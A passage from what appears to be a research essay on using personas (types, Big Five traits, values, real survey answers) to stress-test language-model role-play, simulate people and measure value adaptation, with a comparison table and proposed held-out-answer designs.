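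This matters for value adaptation because a person's values often conflict. A model told that a user is religious may also treat the user as obedient and conventional. Its answers could then match the user's values better on tradition but worse on self-direction.

### Choosing a persona for the purpose

The best source of personas depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Purpose | Type | Trait | Value |
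|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-testing role-play | Familiar characters that are quick to write | Characters with mild or extreme versions of a trait | Characters whose aims conflict |
| Simulating people | Little information about values | Some information about groups, little about individuals | The most information, if it comes from real answers |
| Measuring value adaptation | No target without new data | A rough target for group averages | A precise target, if the researcher holds back some of a person's answers |

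Types are good enough for a first stress test of role-play, which needs clear and varied characters. Traits allow a finer test, such as whether the model plays a slightly untidy character differently from a chaotic one. Values are useful for testing whether a model can handle inner conflict. A character who wants both power and the welfare of friends is harder to play than one who wants only one of them, and the model may drop one aim as the conversation goes on.

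For simulating people, a set of Big Five personas can have a realistic mix of traits, but the model would have to guess most of the personas' values. Survey answers leave less to guess. They are also the only option in the table that has improved predictions of real people's opinions in the studies above, although the improvements for individuals were small.

If a researcher measured value adaptation by telling the model which value to hold, a values questionnaire would mostly test whether the model repeats its prompt. Trait personas avoid some of this circularity because the model has to infer the values. With enough personas, the researcher could compare the model's inferences with the correlations between traits and values that Parks-Leduc and colleagues found. If agreeable personas raised benevolence twice as much as agreeableness predicts in people, the model would be exaggerating a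 real relationship.

Real people's answers allow a stricter test. The researcher could build each persona from half of a person's answers and use the other half as the target, with another person's answers as a control. The same people could also say what they would do in a set of dilemmas, or what advice they would want, and the researcher could give the model those dilemmas in a new conversation. Xu and colleagues have already run most of this design, apart from the dilemmas. The design would work equally well with each person's MBTI type added to half of the prompts, which would show whether the type gives the model any information that the answers don't.
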